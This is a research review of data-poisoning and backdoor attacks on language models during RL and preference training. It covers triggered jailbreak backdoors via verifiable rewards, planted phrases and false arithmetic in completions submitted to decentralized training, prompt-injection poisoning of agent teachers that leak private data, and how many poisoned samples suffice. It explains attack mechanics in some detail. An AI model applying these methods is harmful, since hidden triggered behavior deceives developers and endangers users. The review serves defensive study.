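The success rate rose by roughly 42 to 67 percentage points over the original model's, depending on the model and the task. The attack worked about equally well with all three kinds of task, and the largest model was only slightly more resistant than the others.

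Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed almost the same as models trained on the same clean data. Their safety scores were within 0.6 points, their accuracy on the training task was at most 0.4 points lower, and they improved similarly at math, science and coding. The safety score reflects both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even the original models scored only 27.6 to 38.4 out of 100, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for judging how safe any of them is.

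A developer watching the usual training curves would probably not have noticed the attack. Average reward and the randomness of the model's outputs changed much as they did in clean training, while harmful responses to triggered prompts gradually became more common. On the poisoned prompts, the spread of rewards within each group shrank over time, as one would expect if more of the group's eight completions complied.

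The attack needs carefully prepared prompts as well as the right number of them. When Guo and colleagues left out one part of their screening of the poisoned prompts, the attack's success rate on the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.5% to 32.8% on HarmBench, one of the test sets. The trigger alone succeeds 31.0% of the time on the original model, so poisoning with the less carefully chosen prompts had hardly any effect.

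### Unfamiliar harms and reasoning models

Guo and colleagues also compared their attack with a backdoor planted through supervised fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-3B and 200 poisoned examples for each method. They tested both models on harmful requests like those in training and on two new kinds of task: harmful assignments for AI agents and requests for malicious code.

| Measure | Original model | Supervised backdoor | RLVR backdoor |
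|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, familiar requests | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Average score on four ability tests | 45.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |

The supervised backdoor was stronger on familiar requests and needed fewer examples. But its success rate on the unfamiliar tasks was less than half that of the RLVR backdoor, and it damaged the model's ordinary behavior more. Guo and colleagues explain that supervised training teaches the model particular pairs of prompts and answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens many kinds of harmful output that the model could already produce.

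This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor planted through RLHF generalizes further than a supervised one. But the two backdoors in this comparison also had different triggers. The supervised model's trigger was a made-up word, which means nothing to a model that has not trained on it. The RLVR trigger was an instruction, and a model may apply it to a new kind of task just because it follows instructions. Isolating the effect of the training method would require giving both models the same trigger and testing how the original model responds to it on the unfamiliar tasks.

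Guo and colleagues found that the attack worked on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which works through a problem at length before it answers and so might have been expected to notice that something was wrong with a triggered prompt. Poisoned math training raised the attack success rate from 22.5% to 84.2%, and poisoned code training raised it to 79.6%. The safety score without the trigger fell by less than two points in both cases.

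The attack succeeded slightly more often when the model reasoned for longer: 83.0% of the time below 500 tokens and 87.0% above 1,500. Guo and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack. The evidence for this is weak because the difference is small and they did not deliberately vary the length, so the requests that lead to long reasoning may also be the ones on which the attack works best. Reasoning did not protect this model, but it has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

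### A planted backdoor or a stronger jailbreak

The attack clearly meets one of the four conditions for a backdoor, since the attacker chose the behavior. It largely meets two others, that the behavior depends on a trigger and that the model otherwise behaves normally. The fourth, that training caused the behavior, is harder to establish because the trigger already has some effect on a model that was not trained on the poisoned prompts. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with poisoned math training in the last column.

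| Test set | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 59.0% |
| HarmBench | 23.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 16.9% | 21.4% | 72.0% |
| Average | 14.0% | 23.5% | 65.2% |

These figures also show that the main results overstate how much poisoned training raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B. Guo and colleagues define attack success as the rate on triggered prompts, but the 13.9% they list for the original model matches its average without the trigger. With the trigger, the original model already reaches 23.5%, so poisoned training added about 42 points, not 53. The increases for the other four models may be too high for the same reason.

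Most of the effect still comes from training. On HarmBench, the trigger alone accounts for 8 of the 41.5 points between the first and last columns, and training accounts for the other 33.5. Training's share is even larger under a stricter scoring method that also counts how useful a harmful answer would be. By that method, the trigger lowered the original model's average score from 14.4 to 10.4 out of 100, while the poisoned model scored 37.5 with the trigger.

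The poisoned prompts in the RLVR attack planted something closer to a strengthened jailbreak than to Rando and Tramèr's backdoors, which use SUDO as their trigger. SUDO had no effect on an unpoisoned model, and training gave it a meaning. The trigger in the RLVR attack is an instruction that the original model sometimes obeyed, and training made the model obey it much more often.

Poisoning Qwen2.5-7B gives an attacker a limited practical gain over existing jailbreaks. A published method that rewrites harmful requests to be more persuasive succeeded 74.1% of the time on average against the original model. Against the poisoned model, the trigger alone succeeded 65.2% of the time, and the trigger combined with the rewriting method succeeded 86.0% of the time.

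Guo and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that the trigger strengthens other jailbreaks. Showing this would also require testing the persuasive requests on the poisoned model without the trigger. If those requests also worked better than they did before poisoning, the poison would have weakened the model's safety in general, and the model would no longer behave normally without the trigger. The safety score can't rule this out because it comes from standard safety tests, not jailbreak attempts.

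Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long triggers, even when disguised, are easier to detect than the short ones used in supervised attacks. They also say that their method is impractical for tasks such as classification and sentiment analysis, and that so far it can only plant general jailbreak backdoors. It has not, for example, made a model promote a company or insert a particular flaw into code.

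Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can plant a backdoor even when the trigger does not already work. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used GRPO to train gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. A language model scored the answers, so the rewards were not automatically verifiable. It rewarded full answers to harmful requests when the request included a trigger and penalized them when it did not.

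In the main experiment, the trigger was wording a harmful request as a math problem. The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of new requests worded this way, and after 60 training steps it did so for 82%. Harmful answers to plainly worded requests barely increased. Khursheed and colleagues also gave some models extra training in a set of rules, including one against causing harm. These models started at 1.4% or less and reached 85% to 91% after 120 steps.

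They then repeated the experiment with a trigger that had no effect on the original model. That model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without the trigger. After 150 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests with the trigger and to under 1% without it. This is a much clearer case of a planted backdoor, although it comes from a single training run. Some paragraphs that resembled the trigger, including a paraphrase, also activated the backdoor.

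The model took time to learn to give harmful answers only when the trigger was present. Midway through training, it also gave them to as many as a third of the requests without the trigger. This rate later fell again, probably because the scoring penalized such answers. The scoring may also explain how training could work even though the model almost always refused at first, since a partly helpful answer earned more than a refusal. An outsider who supplies only prompts and reference answers has neither advantage, because a program that checks a math answer gives no partial credit for compliance and no penalty for harm.

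## Crafted trajectories submitted by untrusted contributors

An attacker who poisons RLHF preference labels, or the prompts for automatically checked training, has to wait for the model to produce the unwanted output before a reward can reinforce it. Some training systems remove this obstacle by letting outsiders write the completions.

### Training on other people's completions

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many completions for each update, which takes most of the computing power. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, put this at about 4.5 times the computation of the updates themselves. Completions are text, which is easy to send over the internet, so developers can spread their generation over many separate computers.

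Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on completions generated by volunteers' computers, while a trusted cluster updated the model. The volunteers' computers also ran the tests on generated code and reported rewards, which had to fall within set bounds. The company did not trust these contributors, so it assigned the problems, checked that submissions came from the right model, and expelled contributors whose files failed the checks.

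The company Gensyn went further with SAPO, a method that has no central model. Each participant trains their own model and shares problems, reference answers and completions with the others as plain text. The others score these completions themselves and train on them as if their own models had written them, however unlikely those models would be to do so. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of SAPO with thousands of participants.

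In an experiment with eight small models, this sharing raised the total reward by up to 94%. It also spread the answer format that the checking program required. Amico and colleagues had at first rewarded this format separately, but they dropped the reward because the format spread through the group almost immediately without it. An unwanted habit could spread in the same way if it came with correct answers. Amico and colleagues leave the problem of untrustworthy participants to future work.

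*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes Reliquary, an open network that pays anyone for completions it can verify. In October and November 2026, the network trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on completions from 161 accounts.

### How a correct answer carries a planted phrase

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, presented the first attacks on this kind of training. The simplest one takes four steps:

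1. The attacker takes a math problem from the training data and a correct solution to it. Common datasets include worked solutions.
2. The attacker adds a phrase to the reasoning, such as "All hail to the thief", and leaves the final answer alone.
3. The honest participants receive this completion along with others for the same problem. Their checking program looks only at the format and the final answer, so the completion earns the full reward of 1.
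4. If other completions of the problem failed, this one has a positive advantage, and training makes all of its tokens more likely.

Because GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole completion, the model learns the phrase along with the solution.

Training also reinforces the planted tokens more strongly than most others because they are unexpected. A model computes each token's probability from a raw score, and training on a token with probability $q$ raises its score in proportion to $1-q$. The increase is about a hundred times larger for an unexpected word with a probability of 0.001 than for a routine word with a probability of 0.99 (0.999 versus 0.01).

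Supervised fine-tuning pushes unexpected tokens in the same way. Fanucci and El Hassani show that training on completions from another source adds a term to the update that equals supervised fine-tuning toward that source.

In principle, a trainer can correct for completions that another model wrote. The standard method multiplies each token's update by the token's probability under the trainer's model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If an attacker always inserts the same phrase, the phrase's first word has a probability of 1 under the model that wrote it and almost 0 under the trainer's model, so its update is almost zero. But the trainer needs to know the other model's probabilities, and Fanucci and El Hassani point out that a contributor can misreport them.

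Reliquary avoids the problem by not using the contributors' tokens as training targets. It fixes the random numbers for sampling in advance. At each position, the trainer uses those numbers to work out which token its own model would have picked, and trains on that token. A planted phrase would remain in the context for later tokens, but training would not reinforce it directly. Fanucci and El Hassani designed the method to handle differences between honest contributors' computers and tested it mainly on those. They give no general guarantee against a forger whose completions stay within the network's acceptance limits.

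### How much weight the poisoned completions have

Blagoev and colleagues use a simplified calculation to estimate how many completions an attacker needs. Suppose that a share $p$ of a group is poisoned and that only these completions earn the reward of 1. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each poisoned completion has an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

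Multiplying by their share of the group gives their combined weight in the update:

$$pA = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With 3 poisoned completions in a group of 12, $p$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each poisoned completion has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the nine failures has an advantage of −0.58. The three poisoned completions have a combined weight of 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.43.

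The combined weight is highest, at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned. It falls slowly as the poisoned share shrinks, to 0.4 at one fifth and 0.28 for a single completion in 12, because poisoned completions stand out more from the rest of the group when there are fewer of them, which partly makes up for their smaller number.

The calculation assumes that every honest completion fails, which is realistic only early in training or on hard problems. The table shows what happens to the 3 poisoned completions as more of the 9 honest ones succeed.

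| Correct honest completions | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 3 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 8 of 9 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Better honest models therefore weaken the attack. The poisoned completions get a smaller advantage, and the honest models' correct solutions, which don't contain the phrase, also get a positive advantage. Blagoev and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly different model of the honest rewards. They note that the effect is still strong when honest completions receive an average reward of 0.4.

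### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on networks of four participants, one of whom was malicious and produced 25% of the completions. The participants trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on school-level math problems, or on similar problems that the model had to solve by writing a program. Each iteration used 32 problems, with 12 completions per problem. The team ran every experiment with five random seeds.

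In two of the experiments, all participants answered the same problems, so each group mixed honest and malicious completions. In the other two, each participant chose problems and wrote all 12 completions for them. The table shows how the honest participants' models behaved over 100 iterations.

| What the attacker planted | Who chose the problems | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Shared by all | In nearly 100% of completions after 40 iterations |
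| The false sum "2 and 2 make 5" | Each participant | Success rate of about 90% |
| An unwanted code library | Shared by all | Success rate above 50% |
| Unnecessarily long reasoning | Each participant | Length more than doubled |

For the false sum, the attacker used problems in which adding or multiplying 2 and 2 is a natural step. The submitted solutions gave the result as 5 but then continued with the correct value of 4, so the final answer was right. The honest models learned the error but did not always switch back to 4. In one example, a model calculated 2 + 2 = 5 rides, used the 5 in the next multiplication and gave a wrong total. Accuracy on problems with this step fell considerably. Some of the remaining 10% were also wrong, with results such as 2 + 2 = 3, but Blagoev and colleagues counted only 5 as a success.

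The code attack made models import a library that an attacker might own. Blagoev and colleagues point out that its owner could add malicious functions after developers had released the model, when nobody was still examining the training data. The library in the experiment had only the four basic arithmetic operations, which many programs didn't need. This partly explains the lower success rate. Some models called functions that the library didn't have.

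To make the model's reasoning longer, the attacker sampled 80 completions of each problem from the model in training and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. Every submission was therefore a correct solution that the honest model might have written itself. This was the only one of the four attacks that neither of the paper's two defenses could stop. The defenses were a check on token probabilities and a second model acting as a judge.

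Withholding the reference answers from participants doesn't prevent the attacks. Blagoev and colleagues had the attacker generate several solutions, take the most common answer as correct, and build the poisoned completion around it. The phrase and length attacks worked about as well as before. A KL penalty gave little protection against the phrase attack and slowed honest learning.

Attacks on models with 3 billion parameters also worked, with success rates above 50% after 20 iterations. Most took longer to work than on the smaller models, as the calculation predicts for models that solve more problems. The exception was the length attack, which had a much larger effect, perhaps because larger models are better at producing long reasoning.

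These experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the practical risk. The attacker supplied 96 of the 384 completions (25%) in every iteration, or 3,840 by the time the phrase was nearly universal. The average Reliquary account supplied only 0.6% of the accounts' contributions, so an attacker would need about 40 such accounts to supply the same share.

### Who chooses the problems

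A low share of malicious participants protects a network only if all participants answer the same problems. Blagoev and colleagues found that the phrase attack failed when participants shared problems and the attacker's share was very low. When a large group contains only one poisoned completion, the honest participants largely determine the average reward, and they may solve the problem themselves.

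An attacker who writes a whole group also controls which completions the poisoned ones are compared with. Blagoev and colleagues suggest filling half of the group with poisoned solutions and the other half with gibberish that earns no reward. By the formula above, the combined weight in that group is 0.5, the maximum, no matter how good the honest models are. If the attacker controls a smaller share of the participants, there are fewer such groups, but each has the same weight. In the experiments with the false sum, lowering the attacker's share made little difference.

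Choosing the problems also lets the attacker decide where the behavior appears. The false sum requires problems that involve 2 and 2, so Blagoev and colleagues could test it only when participants chose their own problems. The other three attacks worked whether participants chose their own problems or shared the same ones, and the length attack was much stronger when they shared them.

In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect assigned problems to each contributor's computer using a formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. Validators could repeat the calculation. This was meant to stop contributors from picking easy problems, but it would also hinder an attacker who needs problems of a particular kind. It would not stop an attacker from adding a phrase to the assigned problems.

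SAPO gives contributors much more freedom. They choose which problems to share and supply the reference answers, so a dishonest contributor could apparently make a wrong answer count as correct. In the controlled experiments, participants discarded completions with zero advantage before sampling from the rest. This filter removes groups in which every completion earned the same reward, but a group that mixes poisoned solutions with gibberish would pass. The public demonstration used no filter.

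### What is missing for a backdoor

Blagoev and colleagues call their attacks poisoning and do not claim to have planted a backdoor. All four behaviors meet two of the conditions for a backdoor, because an attacker chose them and training caused them. But the phrase has no trigger and appears in nearly every answer, so a developer would notice it at once. The longer reasoning has no trigger either, and the code library appears in ordinary programming answers. A backdoored model must also behave normally otherwise, which is doubtful in some cases because the honest models earned clearly lower rewards during the code attack and slightly lower rewards during the phrase attack.

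The false sum comes closer to a backdoor because it appears only when a problem involves adding 2 and 2. That condition works somewhat like a trigger, but it is hardly secret, and ordinary users will meet it by accident. The model also didn't have to learn when to show the behavior, because a solution that never adds 2 and 2 can't get that sum wrong. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger requires the model to learn that the same behavior is right in one context and wrong in another.

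A trigger-dependent version would need at least three things:

- The trigger has to appear in some of the training problems. The attacker must be able to write or choose problems, or use a feature that some of them already have.
- In groups with the trigger, completions that show the behavior have to score better than those that don't. They must therefore also contain a correct answer.
- The model has to see enough problems without the trigger and without the behavior. Honest participants would supply these simply by doing their work.

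No published experiment seems to have tested whether completions submitted to a language model's reinforcement learning can plant a backdoor, which would require comparing the honest models' behavior with and without the trigger. Such a backdoor looks feasible in a system like SAPO, where contributors can share their own problems, but this is an inference from separate results. Blagoev and colleagues showed that submitted completions can plant a behavior, and Guo and colleagues showed that GRPO can tie a behavior to a trigger in the prompt.

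Attacks on game-playing and control agents have already planted backdoors by tampering with trajectories. SleeperNets edits an agent's finished episodes, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) mentions a later attack, TrojanentRL, that manipulates the stored trajectories from which the agent learns.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a triggered backdoor in a language model that several parties trained together, but they did so by changing the model's weights directly rather than by poisoning its data. Each participant held a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The attacker held the second quarter and could not see the text or change the data. Before the joint training, the attacker trained a private copy of the model, changing only those layers, to answer harmful requests when the prompt ended in SUDO. During the joint training,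 the attacker added a tenth of the resulting weight change to the same layers of the shared model every 25 steps.

The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and its performance on the intended financial data hardly dropped. The training was supervised fine-tuning, and the attacker altered the model's weights directly. Ersoy and colleagues say the attack would also apply to reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

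### Poisoned web pages and tool outputs

An attacker may be able to corrupt trajectories without contributing any. Developers of AI agents, which browse websites or operate software for a user, often have a strong model (the teacher) carry out tasks, then train a cheaper model (the student) on records of what the teacher did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls only something the teacher encounters, such as a web page or a tool's output.

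In what Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in the environment where the teacher works. If this prompt injection succeeds, the teacher mistakes the instruction for a legitimate request, carries out the attacker's action, and then continues with its task. In the experiments, the action was to send private information to an outside server. The student then trains on a record of a competent agent that leaks data when it sees the hidden text, and learns to do the same.

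The attack was tested on two benchmarks. In $\tau$-Bench, an agent uses software tools to handle customer requests for a shop. In WebArena, it navigates websites. The poisoned records for WebArena also had to pass a filter, in which other language models described each trajectory and kept only those that seemed to make sense.

| Measure | $\tau$-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
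| Poisoned share of the training data | 5% (200 samples) | 2.3% (1,242 samples) |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

A developer would see a student that had become much better at its work. But the hidden instruction sometimes worked on the student even before training, so the attack resembles the one by Guo and colleagues, which strengthens a prompt that already has some effect. The table also can't show how much of the increase in the instruction's success comes from the poison. The untrained Llama model could complete almost no tasks in WebArena, and a student trained on clean records might also have become better at following instructions on a page, including hidden ones.

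Other experiments in the same paper show a clearer case of a backdoor. The attacker supplied trajectories directly and paired the leak with a trigger, which was harmless-looking text that contained no instruction. With 5% of the data poisoned, Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in 99.7% of $\tau$-Bench tasks that contained the trigger. Submitted trajectories can therefore plant a backdoor in a student model trained to imitate them.

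Both kinds of experiment used supervised fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, but they expect that rewarding an agent for completed tasks would not remove the backdoor. The experiments don't show whether a poisoned page could plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning. The agent would be writing its own trajectories, and obeying the page's instruction would have to earn more reward than ignoring it, as with the poisoned prompts of Guo and colleagues. An attacker could arrange this with a page that lets the agent finish its task only after it has obeyed.

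## How many poisoned samples suffice

Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 200 training records for their shop agent, or 5% of its training data, and 1,242 for their web agent, or 2.3%. Which attack needed less poison therefore depends on whether one counts the records or their share of the data. Backdoor researchers use several measures of quantity and often switch between them in their papers.

### Four measures of quantity

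Poisoning can be measured by count, which is the number of samples the attacker has to write or label, or by rate, which is their share of all samples in that stage of training. Rando and Tramèr worked with 42,537 preference pairs, so a rate of 0.5% meant 212 pairs and a rate of 5% about 2,100. If a developer added a million clean pairs, the same 2,100 would be 0.2% of the data, for the same amount of work by the attacker. Rates for game-playing agents look smaller still, such as 0.003% for BadRL, because each step of play counts as a sample.

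Training can also use each poisoned prompt more than once. Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned prompts, which produced 8,000 completions over five passes through the data with eight completions per prompt.

The last measure is the share of the total update that comes from poisoned samples. In GRPO this can differ a lot from the poisoning rate. Suppose a dataset has 8,000 clean problems and 200 poisoned ones, and for 60% of the clean problems, the model's sampled answers are either all right or all wrong. Those groups of answers give no signal, which leaves 3,200 clean groups that do. If all 200 poisoned groups have mixed results, they make up 2.4% of the prompts but 5.9% of the groups that change the model.

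### Evidence for a fixed number

The case for counting poisoned samples, rather than measuring their share of the data, comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

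The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

In this comparison, larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, though these amounts differ only fourfold.

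In another experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the set of samples used for one update. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain number of separate updates on batches with poisoned samples.

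The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages with an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The poisoned share needed therefore fell from 5–9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the smallest dataset, a learning rate 16 times lower raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

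They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding harmless questions and answers, up to 100 times the original amount of data, made little difference, which shows that unrelated data hardly dilutes a jailbreak backdoor. But the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned samples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the developer added thousands of refusals.

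Guo and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which Souly and colleagues did not. They varied the amount of task data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts fixed, and found that the attack worked about equally well. They also trained models on the 200 poisoned prompts alone, which raises the poisoning rate from about 2% to 100%. In all 15 combinations of model and task, the attack success rate was within four percentage points of the rate with clean data mixed in. For Qwen2.5-7B on math, it was 66.5% with only poisoned prompts and 67.1% with clean data added.

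The three full task sets in the experiments had only 8,000 to 13,000 clean examples. The Mellum2 developers used 260,000 prompts in each stage, and 200 poisoned prompts would be 0.08% of a set that size. The attack could plausibly still work at that rate, but the experiments don't establish that it would.

Batch training helps explain why the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the dataset. Each update averages the effects of a fixed number of samples, $B$, so a poisoned sample contributes $1/B$ of one update whether the dataset has ten thousand samples or a million. Adding clean data adds updates without weakening the ones that contain poisoned samples. These extra updates counteract the backdoor only if they change what the model does when the trigger is present.

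This reasoning assumes that training covers the whole dataset. If the developer stops after a set number of updates, the number of poisoned samples used in training depends on the poisoning rate. For example, if 200 of 260,000 prompts are poisoned, a run that draws 20,000 prompts at random would use about 15 poisoned ones.

### Evidence for a fixed share

Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for RLHF. They took their results as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen during training. A second pass of PPO made their attack work at a 3% poisoning rate, but the backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130).

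However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the poisoning rate. The dataset with 5% poison also contained more distinct poisoned pairs, about 2,130 compared with 1,280. More importantly, the second pass repeated only the PPO stage, which can't correct a weak signal from the reward model. The reward model had still trained on 3% poison, which reversed its ranking of triggered answers less thoroughly than 5% did.

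Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the poisoning rate more systematically. They used DPO to make models mention a chosen name when a trigger was present, and varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models. The logarithm of the frequency $f$ with which a model mentioned the name rose roughly in a straight line with the rate $r$. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, they fitted

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

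The formula gives a frequency of 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.5% at a rate of 3%, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. At best, the formula describes low poisoning rates, because a frequency cannot exceed 100%, and for the name Trump the fitted line for the same model already reaches 100% at a poisoning rate of 2.7%.

These results don't show that the share of poisoned pairs matters more than the number either. The dataset size stayed the same, so doubling the share also doubled the number. To separate the two, researchers would have to put the same number of poisoned pairs, say 1,000, into preference datasets of different sizes. No published study seems to have done this for RLHF with PPO.

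The same benchmark also shows that an attack's effect is hard to predict from either number alone. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data for about twenty models. Averaged over four planted names or topics, the trigger increased mentions by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger raised the increase in mentions of Tesla from 5 to 97 points. The effect also depended on the target, since at a 5% poisoning rate on another dataset, the trigger reduced helpfulness scores by 21% to 58%, depending on the model, but honesty scores by at most 12%.

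### Why the training method changes the number

Guo and colleagues compared three training methods, using only poisoned data to train Qwen2.5-3B. Supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples gave an attack success rate of 67.4%, and training on 200 prompts with verifiable rewards gave about the same rate, 68.9%. RLHF was the hardest to poison and produced the weakest backdoor, even though they poisoned about 2,100 pairs, or 5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data, to train the reward model.

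The fourfold difference between supervised training and verifiable rewards is only a rough guide. The supervised runs used a learning rate 200 times higher, and Souly and colleagues showed that this setting strongly affects the number of samples needed. The supervised runs trained only a small set of added weights, which usually calls for a higher learning rate, so the practical difference is smaller than that figure suggests. The two methods were also tested with different triggers.

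One possible reason RLHF takes so many poisoned samples is that they affect the policy only through a reward model, whose reversed rankings may be too weak to change the policy. DPO does not use a separate reward model.

Another explanation is competition from clean examples. Clean harmlessness pairs teach the model the reverse of what the poisoned pairs teach, whereas clean math problems don't oppose a jailbreak backdoor. Competition probably raises the number of poisoned samples needed somewhat, but it can't be the main reason PPO needs so many. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, DPO learned a perfect backdoor from about 850 poisoned pairs alongside the same clean pairs.

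The remaining explanation is that the model must produce the unwanted behavior before a reward can strengthen it. Suppose a model initially gives harmful answers to 1% of triggered prompts. The 200 prompts of Guo and colleagues would yield about 80 harmful completions over the whole run, even if training did not raise that rate. With one PPO pass and one completion per prompt, 212 poisoned prompts would yield about two, and 2,100 would yield about 21. A small number of prompts can therefore be enough if the model answers each one many times.

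This last explanation has the best evidence of the three. Sanderson and colleagues' reward-model attack worked on Llama-3 8B because of just 22 poisoned refusals. Without them, about 2,100 poisoned preference pairs had almost no effect.

### Poison spread over several stages

An attacker who can poison more than one training stage has to decide where to put the poisoned samples. Sanderson and colleagues compared several ways of dividing them between supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Qwen3 1.7B. They added the two poisoning rates to get a total budget, but the two datasets differ greatly in size, so the table also gives the approximate number of poisoned samples.

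| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Sum of the two rates | Total samples | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 2.5% | 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | 450 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.5% (638) | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |

The number of poisoned preference pairs explains most of the pattern in the attack's success, and a few poisoned refusals make those pairs more effective. If the budget is measured by adding the two poisoning rates, the attack seems to become more successful as the budget shrinks from 4% to 1.5%. Sanderson and colleagues measure it this way, so they describe the attack with rates of 2% and 0.5% as having a greater budget than the one with 0.5% and 1%, even though it used about 150 fewer samples.

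In another experiment, two models with 8 billion parameters went through a longer sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO, always with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. When the attacker had poisoned the supervised data but not the DPO data, the clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. The effect of poisoned DPO data lasted into the PPO stage. The number of samples an attacker needs therefore also depends on which training stages follow the poisoned one.

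### What the mathematics guarantees

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved bounds on the number of preference pairs an attacker must add to teach a model a complete target policy (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, and that the policy has a similarly simple form. They also assume that the attacker knows the clean data and the training method, that the attacker can construct a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, and that the developer's training finds the exact optimum.

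For RLHF with a KL penalty and one answer per prompt, an attacker needs at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda \lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert^2 + 2\bar n \lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

added pairs. Here $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ is a set of reward weights that makes the target policy ideal, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 42,500 clean pairs, $\lambda = 1$ and weights of length 1, the bound is about 305,000 pairs, or seven times the clean data.

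The bound guarantees that 305,000 pairs are enough, but a much smaller number might also work. The bound's growth with the dataset therefore doesn't show that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. The bound also applies to attacks that target a whole policy, without a trigger.

A backdoor can require far fewer poisoned pairs in the same linear setting. Suppose that one feature measures how harmful an answer is when the trigger is present, and is zero otherwise. Clean pairs lack the trigger, so they contain no information about this feature's weight. To set the weight to $c$, an attacker only has to overcome the penalty, which takes about $\lambda c^2/0.278$ pairs that differ in this feature alone. If $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 3$, the attacker needs 33 pairs, regardless of the size of the clean dataset.

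This result reverses if the developer averages the loss over all pairs instead of adding it up, but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. The penalty then matters more as the dataset grows, so the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. A neural network is also unlikely to separate triggered and untriggered prompts as fully as this example does, so clean pairs will usually have some effect on the backdoor.

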